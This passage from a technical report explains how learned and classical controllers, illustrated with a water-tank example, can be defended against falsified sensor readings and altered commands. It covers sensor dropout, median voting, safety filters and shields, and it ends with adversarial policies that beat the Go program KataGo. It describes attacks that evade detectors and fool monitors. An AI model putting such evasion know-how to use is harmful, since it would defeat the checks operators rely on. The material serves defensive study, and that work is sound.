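Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method with missing observations and with observations falsified by an attacker. When an observation is missing, the controller uses its own prediction instead, and it earned more reward than the alternatives when many observations were missing. The attacker altered every observation of a simulated ant robot, using the policy's gradients to find harmful changes. Policies that used fewer bits of information earned more reward under this attack. Eysenbach and colleagues claim only "a modicum of robustness" and do not present the method as the best defence. They acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn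 less reward in normal operation.

Keeping the average information per observation low does not limit how strongly the controller responds to a rare reading. Suppose the tank's level is dangerously high once in a thousand steps, and the controller opens the drain fully whenever the sensor reading is that high. Passing on this warning takes only about 0.011 bits per observation on average, so even a strict information limit might allow it. An attacker who falsifies the reading can trigger the warning at every step.

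Eysenbach and colleagues do prove a limit on the loss if the controller stops using its sensors and relies on its predictions. The expected total reward falls by at most

R √(C/2),

where R is the largest possible total reward and C the discounted information used in an episode, in natural-log units of about 1.44 bits. If C is 0.02, the loss is at most 10 per cent of R. But a controller that uses 0.3 bits per observation with a discount factor of 0.99 has a C of about 21, and the bound is then more than three times R. The guarantee says nothing useful at the information rates in some of the paper's own experiments.

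*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) later compared Robust Predictable Control with an ordinary learning algorithm on six walking and running tasks, using random disturbances instead of an attacker. Robust Predictable Control scored 940 on Walker Walk, against 962 for the ordinary algorithm, but only 53 on the harder Humanoid Walk, against 317. Under the strongest random observation noise, Robust Predictable Control kept 79.9 per cent of its reward and the ordinary algorithm kept 77.7 per cent, a small gain compared with the loss on Humanoid Walk.

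You and colleagues' own method penalises action sequences that are hard to predict from the observed states. It scored higher on all six tasks and kept 78.8 per cent of its reward under the same noise. But it doesn't limit how much the controller relies on its readings. If a controller follows every reading exactly, its actions are easy to predict from those readings, but an attacker can steer it by falsifying them.

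### Training with missing sensors

Sensor dropout switches off whole sensors at random during training, so the policy must learn not to depend on any one of them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to handle partial sensor failure, and added a training penalty to reduce jerks when a sensor suddenly fails or returns.

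The pump-speed formula from the previous section shows how this could help against an attacker. There, lowering the more heavily weighted level reading by half a metre raises the pump speed by 18 percentage points. If dropout led the controller to weight the two sensors equally, lowering either reading by the same amount would raise the speed by 10 points. The worst single-sensor attack would be weaker, but lowering both readings by that much would still raise the speed by 20 points.

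However, a plausible false reading is harder to notice than a missing one. The 2025 and 2026 tests of dropout and sensor selection described here covered missing or faulty signals, not deliberate deception.

In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), one of several cooperating agents lost its audio signal at random in half of all steps. A controller that kept a running estimate of the world's state succeeded in 85.2 per cent of trials, down from 91.4 per cent. One that joined its inputs into a single list succeeded in only 30.9 per cent under the same condition.

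Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested a real two-armed robot that had learned from demonstrations. During training, they switched off whichever type of input the policy relied on most and encouraged the policy to rely on its inputs more evenly. In tests, they blanked all camera input with 10 per cent probability each time the robot planned its next movements. Under this vision loss, an ordinary policy's successes fell from 14 to 2 out of 30, while the new method achieved 15 out of 30. A conventional dropout method, which switched off inputs at random and did not encourage more even reliance, failed on many tasks even with the cameras working.

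A controller can also choose which sensors to use while it is running. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) combines dropout training with a rule that rejects sensors whose readings differ too much from a learned model's predictions. This combination performed best on a variety of simulated sensor failures. An attacker could try to avoid rejection by changing a reading slowly. If the controller's estimate follows the false reading, the genuine sensor's readings may eventually be the ones that differ too much from the predictions.

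*MEMBOT* (2025) notes that few studies have made the loss of whole sensors their main subject. Tests of learned controllers under deliberate sensor attacks concern defences other than dropout. *ARMOR* (2025) trained drone controllers under attacks on one sensor and tested them under attacks on another. After training with false satellite positions, its controller succeeded in 60 per cent of tests with a falsified gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation, and in 50 per cent when the accelerometer was falsified too. A controller from an earlier robust training method succeeded in none of these tests and crashed in 60 per cent of the first set and 75 per cent of the second. These results show that protection can carry over between sensors, but not how much dropout would contribute.

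### How many sensors an attacker can control

An operator can add sensors and compare their readings instead of removing sensors. Suppose N sensors measure the plant without noise, each alone is enough to determine the state, and the attacker controls at most s of them, but the operator doesn't know which ones.

All the intact sensors agree on the true state, and there are at least N − s of them. A false state remains possible only if no more than s sensors contradict it, since the defender could then suppose that the attacker controls exactly those sensors. Every intact sensor contradicts it, so the defender can rule it out whenever N − s is greater than s. Recovering the true state therefore requires

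N > 2s.

Detecting the attack is easier, because the defender needs only one intact sensor to contradict the others. This requires N > s.

A single sensor often cannot determine the whole state. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general condition for linear plants. A plant is r-sparse observable if the defender can still work out its full state from the recorded readings and commands after removing any r sensors. When an attacker can corrupt up to s sensors, the defender can always recover the true state if and only if the plant is 2s-sparse observable.

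The 2s arises because the same readings may have two explanations, each with a different group of s sensors being false. Setting both groups aside leaves at least N − 2s sensors, whose readings must fit both explanations. If those sensors are always enough to determine the state, the two explanations must give the same state.

In the tank model that includes the pump's flow as part of the state, a level sensor reveals both the level and the flow, because the controller knows its drain commands and can see how fast the level changes. A flow meter reveals only the flow. If the tank has two level sensors and a flow meter, and an attacker makes one level sensor read half a metre too high, the flow meter's reading fits both level sensors equally well. The operator can detect the attack but can't tell which level is right, even though there are more than twice as many sensors as attacked ones.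 With three level sensors, the operator could identify the false one.

If a plant is not s-sparse observable, some attacks are undetectable. If it is s-sparse observable but not 2s-sparse observable, the defender can narrow the state to a finite list of possibilities. That may still be enough for a safety filter, which can look for a command that is safe in every state on the list.

Finding the list can take a lot of computing. The direct method tries every group of sensors that might be intact, and the general problem is NP-hard. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster method that splits the state into components that evolve separately. It then finds each component's value by majority vote among the sensors that can measure it. The vote is always right if at least 2s + 1 sensors can measure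 each component.

With fewer sensors, a false value can pass the vote. In one simulation, the attacker controls 5 of 11 sensors, and 9 sensors measure each component. Only four of those nine may be intact, so the defender must accept any value with at least four votes. Nine votes can support at most two such values, one of which is the true value, so at most one false value can survive for each component. For it to survive, the attacker's sensors must agree with one another, since unrelated false values would each get too few votes, and their readings must change over time as the real plant's would.

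These results assume noise-free readings and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. Tan and colleagues leave noisy readings to future work.

### Five level sensors

For a single quantity such as the tank's level, the median is a simple vote that also works with noisy readings. Suppose the true level is 3.00 metres and three intact sensors read 2.98, 3.00 and 3.02. The attacker makes two others read 0.50. In order, the readings are

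0.50, 0.50, 2.98, 3.00, 3.02,

so the median is 2.98. The mean is 2.00, low enough to make a controller start filling a tank that needs no more water.

The median is the third-lowest of the five readings. Two false readings cannot fill the three lowest places, so at least one intact reading is no higher than the median. They cannot fill the three highest places either, so at least one intact reading is no lower. The median therefore stays between the lowest and highest intact readings, however extreme the false ones are. A third compromised sensor breaks this guarantee. If the attacker also changes 3.02 to 0.50, the median falls to 0.50.

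| False readings of 0.50 | Median | Does disagreement reveal the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 3.00 | No attack |
| 1 or 2 | About 3.00 | Yes |
| 3 or 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.50 | No |

If three or four readings were false, the median would be wrong, but an alarm based on disagreement between readings would still sound. The operator would know that something was wrong but not which readings to trust.

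In normal operation, the median gives slightly worse estimates than the mean. If each sensor has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres, the standard deviation of the error is about 0.009 metres for the mean of five sensors and 0.011 for the median. An attacker who controls two of the five can also bias the median by always reporting low values, which makes it equal to the lowest reading from the other three. The median is then about 0.017 metres too low on average, which is too small an error to matter much in this tank.

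The median helps only if the operator calculates it before the policy sees the readings, because a learned policy that receives all five directly could come to rely almost entirely on one of them.

### The median under a deliberate attack

Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, tested the same principle on learned robot controllers, using overlapping predictions instead of several sensors. These controllers plan several movements from each camera observation. Because the plans overlap, a controller may have seven or eight predictions for the same moment, which the standard method combines with a weighted mean. Jiang replaced the mean with the median of each component of the command.

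In simulation, the attacker falsified several consecutive camera observations out of every seven. With three of every seven falsified, a robot arm that had to put a can into a bin succeeded in 33.5 per cent of 200 trials when the controller used the mean of its predictions for each moment, and in 67.5 per cent when it used the median. Whenever fewer than half the predictions for a moment came from falsified observations, the median stayed within the range of the predictions from genuine ones, as is mathematically guaranteed. Jiang counted 53,704 such moments in two tasks, and the mean fell outside that range in 81 to 93 per cent of them, depending on the setting.

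Making the attacker's search ten times longer did not weaken the defence. At every level of effort, the median recovered between 75 and 82 per cent of the success lost to the attack. The median protects against a certain number of falsified inputs, whatever their size, whereas robust training usually protects against falsifications up to a certain size.

However, staying within the intact range does not guarantee success. In a task that involved placing a square nut on a peg, Jiang let an idealised attacker choose any values for three corrupted predictions. When the attacker pushed the median as far as possible at each moment, the success rate was 83.5 per cent. The rate fell to 65 per cent when the attacker kept pushing the median in the same direction, because the small errors added up.

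Jiang expects the argument to apply to several cameras but did not test this, and all the experiments were simulations.

### When sensors fail together

The number of sensors is a useful measure of protection only if an attacker has to compromise them separately. If each of five level sensors has an independent 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that a majority (three or more) are compromised is about 0.12 per cent. But if all five send their readings through one network box, which an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of controlling, the total risk is about 1.1 per cent. Adding two more sensors reduces the chance that a majority are compromised individually to 0.02 per cent, but the total risk stays just above 1 per cent because the new sensors use the same box.

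Five sensors of the same model can share a software flaw or password, and all the navigation receivers on a ship may depend on the same satellite signals.

Comparing the readings with each other cannot detect an error that shifts all of them equally. If an attacker adds b to every reading, the differences between readings don't change, and the mean and median both move by b. Jiang proves that no method that depends only on these differences can detect such an error. In the simulations, a patch that looked printed was placed in the robot's view and affected every prediction in nearly the same way. The success rate was 19 per cent with either the mean or the median.

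Two monitors that compare predictions had the same weakness. With alarm thresholds set by their published rules, one never raised an alarm under the patch and the other raised one in 2 per cent of trials, although the robot succeeded in only 4 per cent. A measurement that the patch cannot affect, such as contact with the can, would provide an independent check.

A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank is therefore more useful than a sixth copy of the existing level sensor, because it measures the water level by a different physical effect and sends its readings over a separate cable.

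### When every sensor is false

An attacker who controls all the sensors still has to avoid triggering the detector, and in some plants this limits the error in the state estimate. In *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) analyse a controller that estimates the state from a model and corrects the estimate with each reading. An alarm sounds if a reading differs from its predicted value by more than a threshold ν.

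Suppose, unlike in the running example, that a tank's outflow rises with its level, so deviations fade by themselves at a rate α. The estimate moves towards each reading at a rate K, and unknown flows change the level at a rate of at most d. If the attacker always keeps the difference just below the alarm threshold, the error in the estimate can grow to

(d + Kν) / α.

With α = 0.1, K = 0.5 per minute, d = 0.01 metres per minute and sensor noise of at most 0.02 metres, the largest error without an attack is 0.03 metres. The lowest threshold that never gives a false alarm is about 0.053 metres. An attacker who stays below this threshold can cause an error of 0.37 metres.

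The controller can reduce the error an attacker can cause by giving less weight to its sensor readings. Lowering K to 0.1 limits that error to 0.18 metres, but it raises the largest normal error to 0.06 metres and the threshold needed to avoid false alarms to 0.08. With K at zero, the attacker has no influence, but the controller also ignores genuine readings. Stafström and colleagues propose an optimisation method for making this trade-off. They also find that a threshold that never gives false alarms will rarely keep the error under attack as small as the normal error.

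In the running example, an error in the level estimate does not shrink on its own, so α is zero and the error can grow without limit. Stafström and colleagues prove that no such bound exists for unstable plants either. An attacker who controls every sensor can then move the estimate as far from the truth as they like, given enough time.

### Removing, adding or authenticating a sensor

The best defense depends on how the attacker would deceive the controller. Authentication lets the controller reject messages altered on the way from the sensor, but it doesn't help if the sensor's own reading is false.

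| Form of deception | Remove the reading | Add a sensor | Authenticate the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters messages on the network | Blocks this reading | Helps if the new sensor uses another route | Blocks the alteration |
| An attacker tampers with the sensor or deceives it physically | Blocks this reading | Helps if the new sensor isn't affected in the same way | No protection |
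| A true observation triggers a bad reaction, as in You Shall Not Pass | Blocks this reaction | Little protection, since the reading is true | No protection |

Removing a reading from the controller's observations makes sense when an attacker can easily influence it and the controller rarely needs it. But removal also weakens cross-checking. Removing one of the tank's five level sensors reduces the number of false sensors the median can withstand from two to one. With six sensors the number is still two, and it takes seven to reach three.

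Authenticating one level sensor can protect the controller from deception better than adding two sensors. If an attacker can neither alter the authenticated sensor's messages nor deceive the sensor itself, its readings give the true level whatever the others show. The operator should still keep the other sensors, because the protected one may break, and a slow fault in it would be hard to notice without other readings for comparison.

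## Limiting the actions a deceived controller can take

If an attacker controls enough sensors, cross-checking fails and the controller bases its commands on false readings. The damage then depends on what those commands can do to the plant. A defender can limit the size of the commands, or add a component that checks each one before the machinery carries it out.

### How far a capped command can push the plant

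Suppose a tank's outflow rises with its level, so that a deviation x from the normal level shrinks by a tenth at each step unless the controller intervenes:

x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + u(k).

The command u, in centimetres of level per step, can be at most ū in either direction. An attacker who holds u at ū, starting from the normal water level, raises the water by ū (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which approaches 10ū. If the tank overflows at 50 cm above normal, a cap of 5 cm per step makes an overflow impossible, however long the attack lasts. With a cap of 8 cm per step, the tank overflows at the tenth step.

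This calculation gives the reachable set, which is all the states into which permitted commands can drive the plant. It doesn't use the readings or the policy, so it holds for every kind of deception. But it only works if deviations shrink by themselves. In the running example, the level stays where it is until the pump or valve changes it, so a cap only slows the change. At 5 cm per step, the water rises 50 cm in ten steps, and at 1 cm per step it takes fifty. If deviations grow by themselves, a cap cannot keep the plant within any bounds.

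Disturbances reduce the safety margin. If rain can add 1 cm per step, the cap has to fall from 5 to 4 cm. The cap also limits what the controller can do in an emergency. If fire crews draw 8 cm per step and the pump can add only 5 cm, the level settles 30 cm below normal. An operator who fears only flooding can cap filling but not draining, which still rules out an overflow.

### Plants with several states

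With several states and commands, the exact reachable set is usually too complicated to compute. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, enclose it in an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. For m commands with uᵢ² ≤ qᵢ, they look for a matrix P and a number a between 0 and 1 such that V = xᵀPx always satisfies

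V(next) ≤ a V(now) + (1 − a) Σ uᵢ² / qᵢ.

The sum cannot exceed m, so the right-hand side is at most a weighted average of V(now) and m. If V starts at zero, it never exceeds m, and the state never leaves the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ m.

In the one-tank example, a = 0.9 and P = 0.01/ū² meet the condition. After multiplying both sides by 100ū², the right side exceeds the left by (0.3x − 3u)², which is never negative. The ellipsoid is then x² ≤ 100ū², so |x| is at most 10ū, the same limit as before.

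For larger plants, software tries many values of a and finds the smallest ellipsoid for each by convex optimisation. Given a list of dangerous states, it can also find the loosest limits whose ellipsoid avoids them. In an example with two states and two commands, Kafash and colleagues cut the limits on the squared commands from 8 and 10 to 7.54 and 5.14. The largest commands therefore fall from 2.83 and 3.16 to 2.75 and 2.27, or by 3 and 28 per cent. Adding a second dangerous region raises the cuts to 53 and 72 per cent.

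The ellipsoid is larger than the true reachable set, which makes the caps stricter than necessary. When the danger lies beyond a single flat boundary, one can compute the worst case exactly by adding up the largest push each command can give towards the boundary at every step. In the example with one dangerous region, the boundary is at 3. The original caps let the plant reach 3.24, while the new ones let it reach only 2.63. Cutting the second command by about 12 per cent and leaving the first alone would have been enough.

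### Capping only what comes over the network

Kafash and colleagues also simulate three vehicles driving a metre apart at 60 km/h. Each vehicle keeps its distance with its own radar or laser sensor, and a second controller adds corrections based on data the vehicles exchange by radio. Because the attacker falsifies the corrections, the defenders cap only those. The caps fall from about 1 metre per second squared to between 0.17 and 0.22.

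An attack that starts after 25 seconds makes two of the vehicles collide under the original caps. The new caps prevent the collision, but the vehicles take longer to reach the desired speed. The guarantee assumes that each vehicle's own distance control works properly, but an attacker who deceives the radar changes the behaviour that the calculation relies on.

### Filters that reshape commands

A fixed cap treats a short burst in the same way as a sustained command, although only the sustained one fills the tank. A filter can distinguish them. Suppose a device at the pump receives u, keeps a running average m of past commands, and passes on v:

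v(k) = u(k) − 0.5 m(k)

m(k+1) = 0.9 m(k) + 0.1 u(k).

From rest, a new command passes at full size, then gradually falls to half if it is sustained. The worst sequence of commands can now push the level to about 6.5 times the largest command received, instead of 10 times, so the device can accept commands of up to 7.7 cm per step. If the controller keeps commanding 7.7 cm per step, the pump delivers more than 5 cm per step for the first twelve steps and eventually settles at about 3.8 cm.

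Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, design such filters by optimisation for linear plants that are stable by themselves. The optimisation keeps the reachable set of plant and filter inside a safe region and limits how far the filtered commands may differ from the originals. The difference is measured by the H-infinity norm, the largest ratio of the change to the original command over all frequencies. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the process in its normal range, so a looser filter may be enough.

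In an example from Escudero and colleagues, an attacker could damage two actuators while the process appeared normal, and the filter prevented this. They argue that a filter restricts the controller less than a fixed cap because a filter's effect can vary with frequency. But their published filter multiplies both commands by about 0.46 at every frequency, so the example hardly demonstrates that advantage.

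Caps and these filters do not use sensor readings, so false readings cannot affect them. For the same reason, they cannot allow a larger command when the tank is nearly empty.

### Safety filters and shields

A safety filter does take the plant's state into account. The usual method starts from a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones, and requires every command to satisfy

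h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now),

with η between 0 and 1. Control engineers call h a control barrier function. The filter passes any command that meets the condition and replaces any other with the closest one that does.

For the tank, h is the remaining headroom, 50 − x. With η = 0.2, a command may use up at most a fifth of the headroom in one step, which gives

u ≤ 10 − 0.1x.

The filter therefore permits 10 cm per step at the normal level, 6 cm when the water is 40 cm above normal, and 5 cm at the brim. A fixed cap would allow only 5 cm per step at every water level.

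When the plant has a finite number of states, the filter is usually called a shield. To compute it, software starts with the set of states that are not dangerous. It removes every state in which no action keeps the plant inside the set with the required probability, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. In each remaining state, the shield permits only the actions that keep the plant inside the set with that probability. If "overflow" is added to the three-level tank as a dangerous state, the shield blocks only filling at the high level.

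The learned policy can choose any action the shield permits, and nobody needs to understand its neural network. But the shield requires correct information about the plant's current state.

### When the filter reads a false level

Suppose an attacker reports the normal level to the tank's filter at every step. The filter then permits 10 cm per step, the true level rises toward 100 cm above normal, and the tank overflows at the seventh step. The cruder cap of 5 cm would have prevented the overflow. A filter that relies on falsified readings can therefore be more dangerous than a cap that uses no readings.

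The simplest remedy is to give the filter a sensor that the attacker can't reach, such as the float switch. Otherwise, the filter has to allow for every state the tank could be in. If the readings leave two possible levels, 0 and 40 cm above normal, with limits of 10 and 6 cm respectively, the filter applies the 6 cm limit.

Tan and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a filter for linear plants. The filter uses recent readings and commands to find every state the plant could be in if at most s sensors are false. Among the commands that are safe for all of those states, it picks the one closest to the requested command. In their example, a vehicle has eight sensors, two for each coordinate of its position and velocity, and the attacker controls three. The filter tests all 56 groups of five sensors that might be intact and finds four possible states. It cannot determine which is the true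 one, but it keeps the vehicle inside its permitted square.

Sometimes no command is safe for every state on the list. For example, a plant's deviation from its target, x, might grow by a tenth each step without control, so that x(k+1) = 1.1 x(k) + u(k), and have to stay between −50 and 50. If x is 50, the command u must be −5 or lower, and if x is −50, it must be 5 or higher. Whenever two possible states are more than about 91 apart, no command is safe for both.

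Sensor redundancy determines whether the filter can run out of safe commands. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nonlinear plants. If the defender can still work out the state after removing any 2s sensors, the idealised filter, which assumes an exact model, always has a safe command. If the defender can do so only after removing any s sensors, the plant stays safe as long as the filter keeps finding a safe command, which is hard to check in advance.

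In the paper's simulation, a remote controller steers a vehicle using only two position sensors, and the attacker falsifies both. The false readings show the vehicle following its planned curve inside a safe band when it has actually left the band. A filter on board prevents this by reading five sensors and correcting the remote commands when the vehicle is near the edge. Because the filter checks every command regardless of its source, the same proof covers an attacker who takes over the remote controller. The method requires that any three of the five sensors be enough to determine the vehicle's position and direction, which isn't the case if the vehicle stands still or always moves parallel to one of the axes.

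Tan and colleagues' faster method for linear plants, which votes on each component of the state separately, can still leave too many combinations to test in time. Twenty components with two possible values each give more than a million combinations. Their filter avoids listing them by taking the most dangerous value of each component separately, even if those values could never occur together. It therefore never underestimates the danger, but it alters commands more than an exact filter would.

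In their simulation with 5 false sensors out of 11, the plant was unstable without control, so a cap alone could not have protected it. The filter kept the plant inside its limits and farther from the boundary than the exact methods did. A safe command always existed in this test because the plant had a separate command for each state.

### Shields for unreliable perception

A shield can also get the state wrong without any attack, for instance when a neural network misclassifies a camera image. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) design a shield for this case in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They assume that the defender knows the plant's dynamics and estimates from labelled images how often each true state produces each observation.

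They use intervals instead of single error rates because the data are limited. If a camera never mistook a high tank for a low one in 100 labelled images, the 95 per cent interval for that error still extends to 3.6 per cent. For 95 per cent confidence that all nine such intervals contain their true error rates, this one has to extend to 5.7 per cent.

While the plant runs, the shield tracks the range of probabilities for each state that is consistent with the observations. It permits an action only if, even under the least favorable probabilities in those ranges, there is at least a chosen probability β that an ordinary shield would permit the action in the true state.

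Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the calculation with two states, which could stand for "not high" and "high" in the tank. Suppose the probability of "not high" is between 0.4 and 0.6, the level stays the same, and the camera now reports "not high". It gives this report with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 when the report is true, and between 0.2 and 0.4 when the tank is high. The lowest possible new probability of "not high" is

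0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is 0.87. If filling is acceptable only when the tank is not high, the shield permits it for β = 0.5 and blocks it for β = 0.6.

The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie within the intervals, even if they vary from step to step. An attacker who can falsify any image breaks this condition, because they can make a high tank look low every time. The defender could widen the intervals to cover a weaker attacker who gets a false image through at most 10 per cent of the time. In the example, the lowest probability would then fall from 0.54 to 0.48, and the shield would block filling at β = 0.5 too.

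The bound β applies to each decision, so the risk accumulates over a run. If 20 decisions each carried an independent 5 per cent risk of an unacceptable action, the chance of at least one would be 64 per cent. Raising β reduces this risk but can leave the system stuck with no permitted action, so a fair comparison of shields has to count both how often the system gets stuck and how often it fails. An earlier shield by Carr and colleagues considers only which states are possible, not how probable they are. Scarbro and Mangal show that this shield can be too cautious to be useful.

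They tested their shield and its variants on four simulated tasks, including aircraft taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart, and report better safety than existing methods. The version with the full guarantee is practical only for smaller models. Another version, which samples possible beliefs, needs less computation and can handle larger models, but it lacks that guarantee.

### Policies trained to be safe

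Safe reinforcement learning builds the limit into the policy. The controller learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping some measure of harm below a set level. But it learns this from true readings, and maximizing reward often brings it close to that level.

Suppose the reward grows with the amount of stored water, and the controller learns to aim for 48 cm above normal, just below the brim at 50 cm. Given a reading r, it sets u = 48 − 0.9r. If the reading is b centimetres too low, the next level is 48 + 0.9b, so an error of 2.3 cm makes the tank overflow. A controller that aimed for 30 cm could tolerate errors of up to 22 cm. Aiming 18 cm lower therefore forces an attacker to falsify the reading by about ten times as much to cause an overflow.

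The attack also raises the reward, because the tank holds more water. An operator who watches for a drop in reward would see an improvement until the tank overflowed.

Capping the pump at 5 cm per step prevents the overflow whatever reading the controller receives. The controller can still hold the water at 48 cm, which takes only 4.8 cm per step, but it needs 31 steps instead of one to fill the tank from the normal level.

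### Commands altered after the controller

An attacker who alters commands on their way to the machinery bypasses every check inside the controller. A policy can still allow for the machinery doing something other than what the controller commanded.

Suppose the operator of the three-level tank wants it full before a drought. A step now costs 0 at the high level, 2 at the middle and 6 at the low. Pumping still adds 1, and filling a high tank adds another 15 for the overflow. With γ = 0.8, the best policy fills the tank and then holds, and its total cost from the middle level is 3.

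An attacker who controls the pump and valve, like the covert actuator that Santi and colleagues studied, can run the pump unnoticed while the controller orders "hold" at the high level. This raises the total cost from 3 to 67.

The defender can plan for this as a game, in which the controller picks an action a and the attacker picks the most expensive substitute b with the same effect on the level:

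V(s) = min over a of [ max over b of c(s, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

For the tank, the solution is to alternate between filling at the middle level and draining at the high level. Each command then has a different effect on the level, so the attacker can't substitute another command without being detected. The total is 8.3 with or without an attacker who tries to stay hidden. Alternating is better than filling and holding if the probability of an attack is above about 8 per cent. An attacker who doesn't mind being detected can still cause an overflow.

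Adversarial training on actions prepares the controller for that kind of attacker. During training, a simulated attacker replaces each command with a fixed probability, choosing the most harmful action available. If that probability is 20 per cent, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = 0.8 × min over a of Q(s, a) + 0.2 × max over b of Q(s, b).

The best policy then keeps the tank at the middle level, where a single unwanted "fill" cannot cause an overflow. If the attacker replaces only 10 per cent of commands, the best policy is still to fill the tank and hold. The policy that training produces therefore depends on the assumed strength of the attack.

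The table compares total costs from the middle level.

| Defence | No attack | Hidden substitution | 20% of commands replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: fill and hold | 3 | 67 | 16.3 |
| Planning against hidden substitution: alternate | 8.3 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Training against replaced commands: stay at the middle | 10 | 10 | 13.8 |
| Fill and hold, with a float switch on the pump | 3 | 3 | 6.9 |

Training reduces the cost of open attacks by only about 15 per cent and more than triples the cost of normal operation. The float switch does better in every column because it acts on the pump's power supply, after the point where the attacker alters the command.

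### Before or after the compromised point

Each limit protects only against tampering that happens before the command reaches it.

| Protection | False readings | Compromised controller | Commands altered on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap in the controller's software | Holds | Attacker can remove it | No protection |
| Cap or input filter at the actuator | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Safety filter in the controller, using the same readings | May approve harmful commands | Attacker can remove it | No protection |
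| Safety filter at the actuator, with trusted or sufficiently redundant readings | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Policy trained against altered commands | Not designed for this | No protection | Reduces the damage |

"Holds" assumes that the plant behaves as the calculation requires and, for a safety filter, that a safe command exists.

Many modern pumps and valves have their own processors and network connections, so a cap set at the actuator may be a setting that an intruder can change remotely. A mechanical stop or a smaller pipe prevents this, as a hard-wired float switch does. But the operator then has to visit the site to change the limit, which can delay the response to an emergency that requires more than the cap allows.

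## Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Some of the defences described so far were tested only against attackers who knew nothing about them. The masked runner, for instance, beat a blocker that had trained against the unmasked one. A test like this shows that a defence stops an existing attack. To find out whether the defence also raises the attack cost, the tester has to let the attacker start again with the defence in place, then compare the cost of a successful attack with and without it.

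### The damage-against-cost curve

Before running any attack, the tester defines what counts as harm, which channels the attacker can falsify and what the attacker knows. These must be the same for the undefended and defended controllers, or the comparison is meaningless. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An operator can keep a watermark's random numbers secret and replace them after a leak, but hiding a detector's design from employees, suppliers and readers of the paper that introduced it is much harder.

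Suppose the operator of the water tank has retrained the controller to tolerate false level readings. The harm is an overflow within a day. The attacker can shift both level readings by up to a set amount (the attack budget) and can practise on a copy of the controller, but can't see its network's weights. The table gives invented figures for the share of simulated days on which the tank overflows. The "old attack" is the one the attacker trained against the undefended controller.

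| Largest shift | No defence | Defended, old attack | Defended, retrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.2 m | 30% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.3 m | 70% | 3% | 30% |
| 0.4 m | 95% | 4% | 70% |
| 0.5 m | 100% | 6% | 95% |

Plotting damage against budget gives one curve for each column. If success means an overflow on half the days, an attacker facing no defence needs a shift of about 0.25 metres, halfway between two rows. The old attack never succeeds against the defended tank. After retraining, the attacker needs about 0.35 metres, so the defence increases the required shift by about 0.1 metres.

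The defence prevents more than half of the overflows at a budget of 0.3 metres but almost none at 0.5 metres, so testing at a single budget would miss the difference.

The tester can also use the curve to check the search for attacks. An attacker with a larger budget can still use a smaller shift, so if the measured damage falls as the budget grows, the search missed a better attack. The same is true if damage falls as the attacker's knowledge grows, as it did in some tests of Xiong and colleagues' defence. The tester should therefore record the worst damage that any attack caused at or below each budget.

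### What a failed attack leaves open

If the retrained attacker floods the tank on half the days with shifts of 0.35 metres, then an attacker needs shifts of at most 0.35 metres to do that much damage. A failed attack shows very little, because a longer or cleverer search might have succeeded. For the same reason, the worst damage possible may be greater than the worst found so far.

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the shift an attacker needs, and a proof sets a lower limit. Suppose a certificate showed that shifting the readings by up to 0.15 metres can never flood the tank on half the days. The smallest shift that does so would then lie between 0.15 and 0.35 metres, and further attacks or better proofs could only narrow that range. The proof would not cover an attacker who leaves the readings alone and alters the commands.

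Without a proof of robustness, defenders can be left answering one attack at a time. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes how training machine learning models against single-step attacks led to multi-step attacks, which led to another defence that later attacks defeated.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, define the attack cost of a game-playing program as the least computing power needed, over all possible training methods, to train an opponent that beats it in a stated share of games. Experiments can give only an upper limit, because nobody can try every method. Even without an experiment, a 50 per cent success rate is known to take no more computing power than training the program did, because a copy of the program wins half its games against the original. An attacker who can steal the weights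 can reach that rate without any training.

### Three defences for a Go program

Tseng and colleagues tested defences in Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. They expected the game to favour the defender because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and learning to play well already means learning to beat an opponent.

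The defences were meant to stop a known attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97 per cent of games, although they were trained with less than 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and lost to amateurs. In their "cyclic" attack, they lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. People can easily learn to avoid this.

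For the first defence, KataGo's developer had already begun, in December 2022, to start a small share of its training games from hand-written positions that showed the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board through small neighbourhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings.

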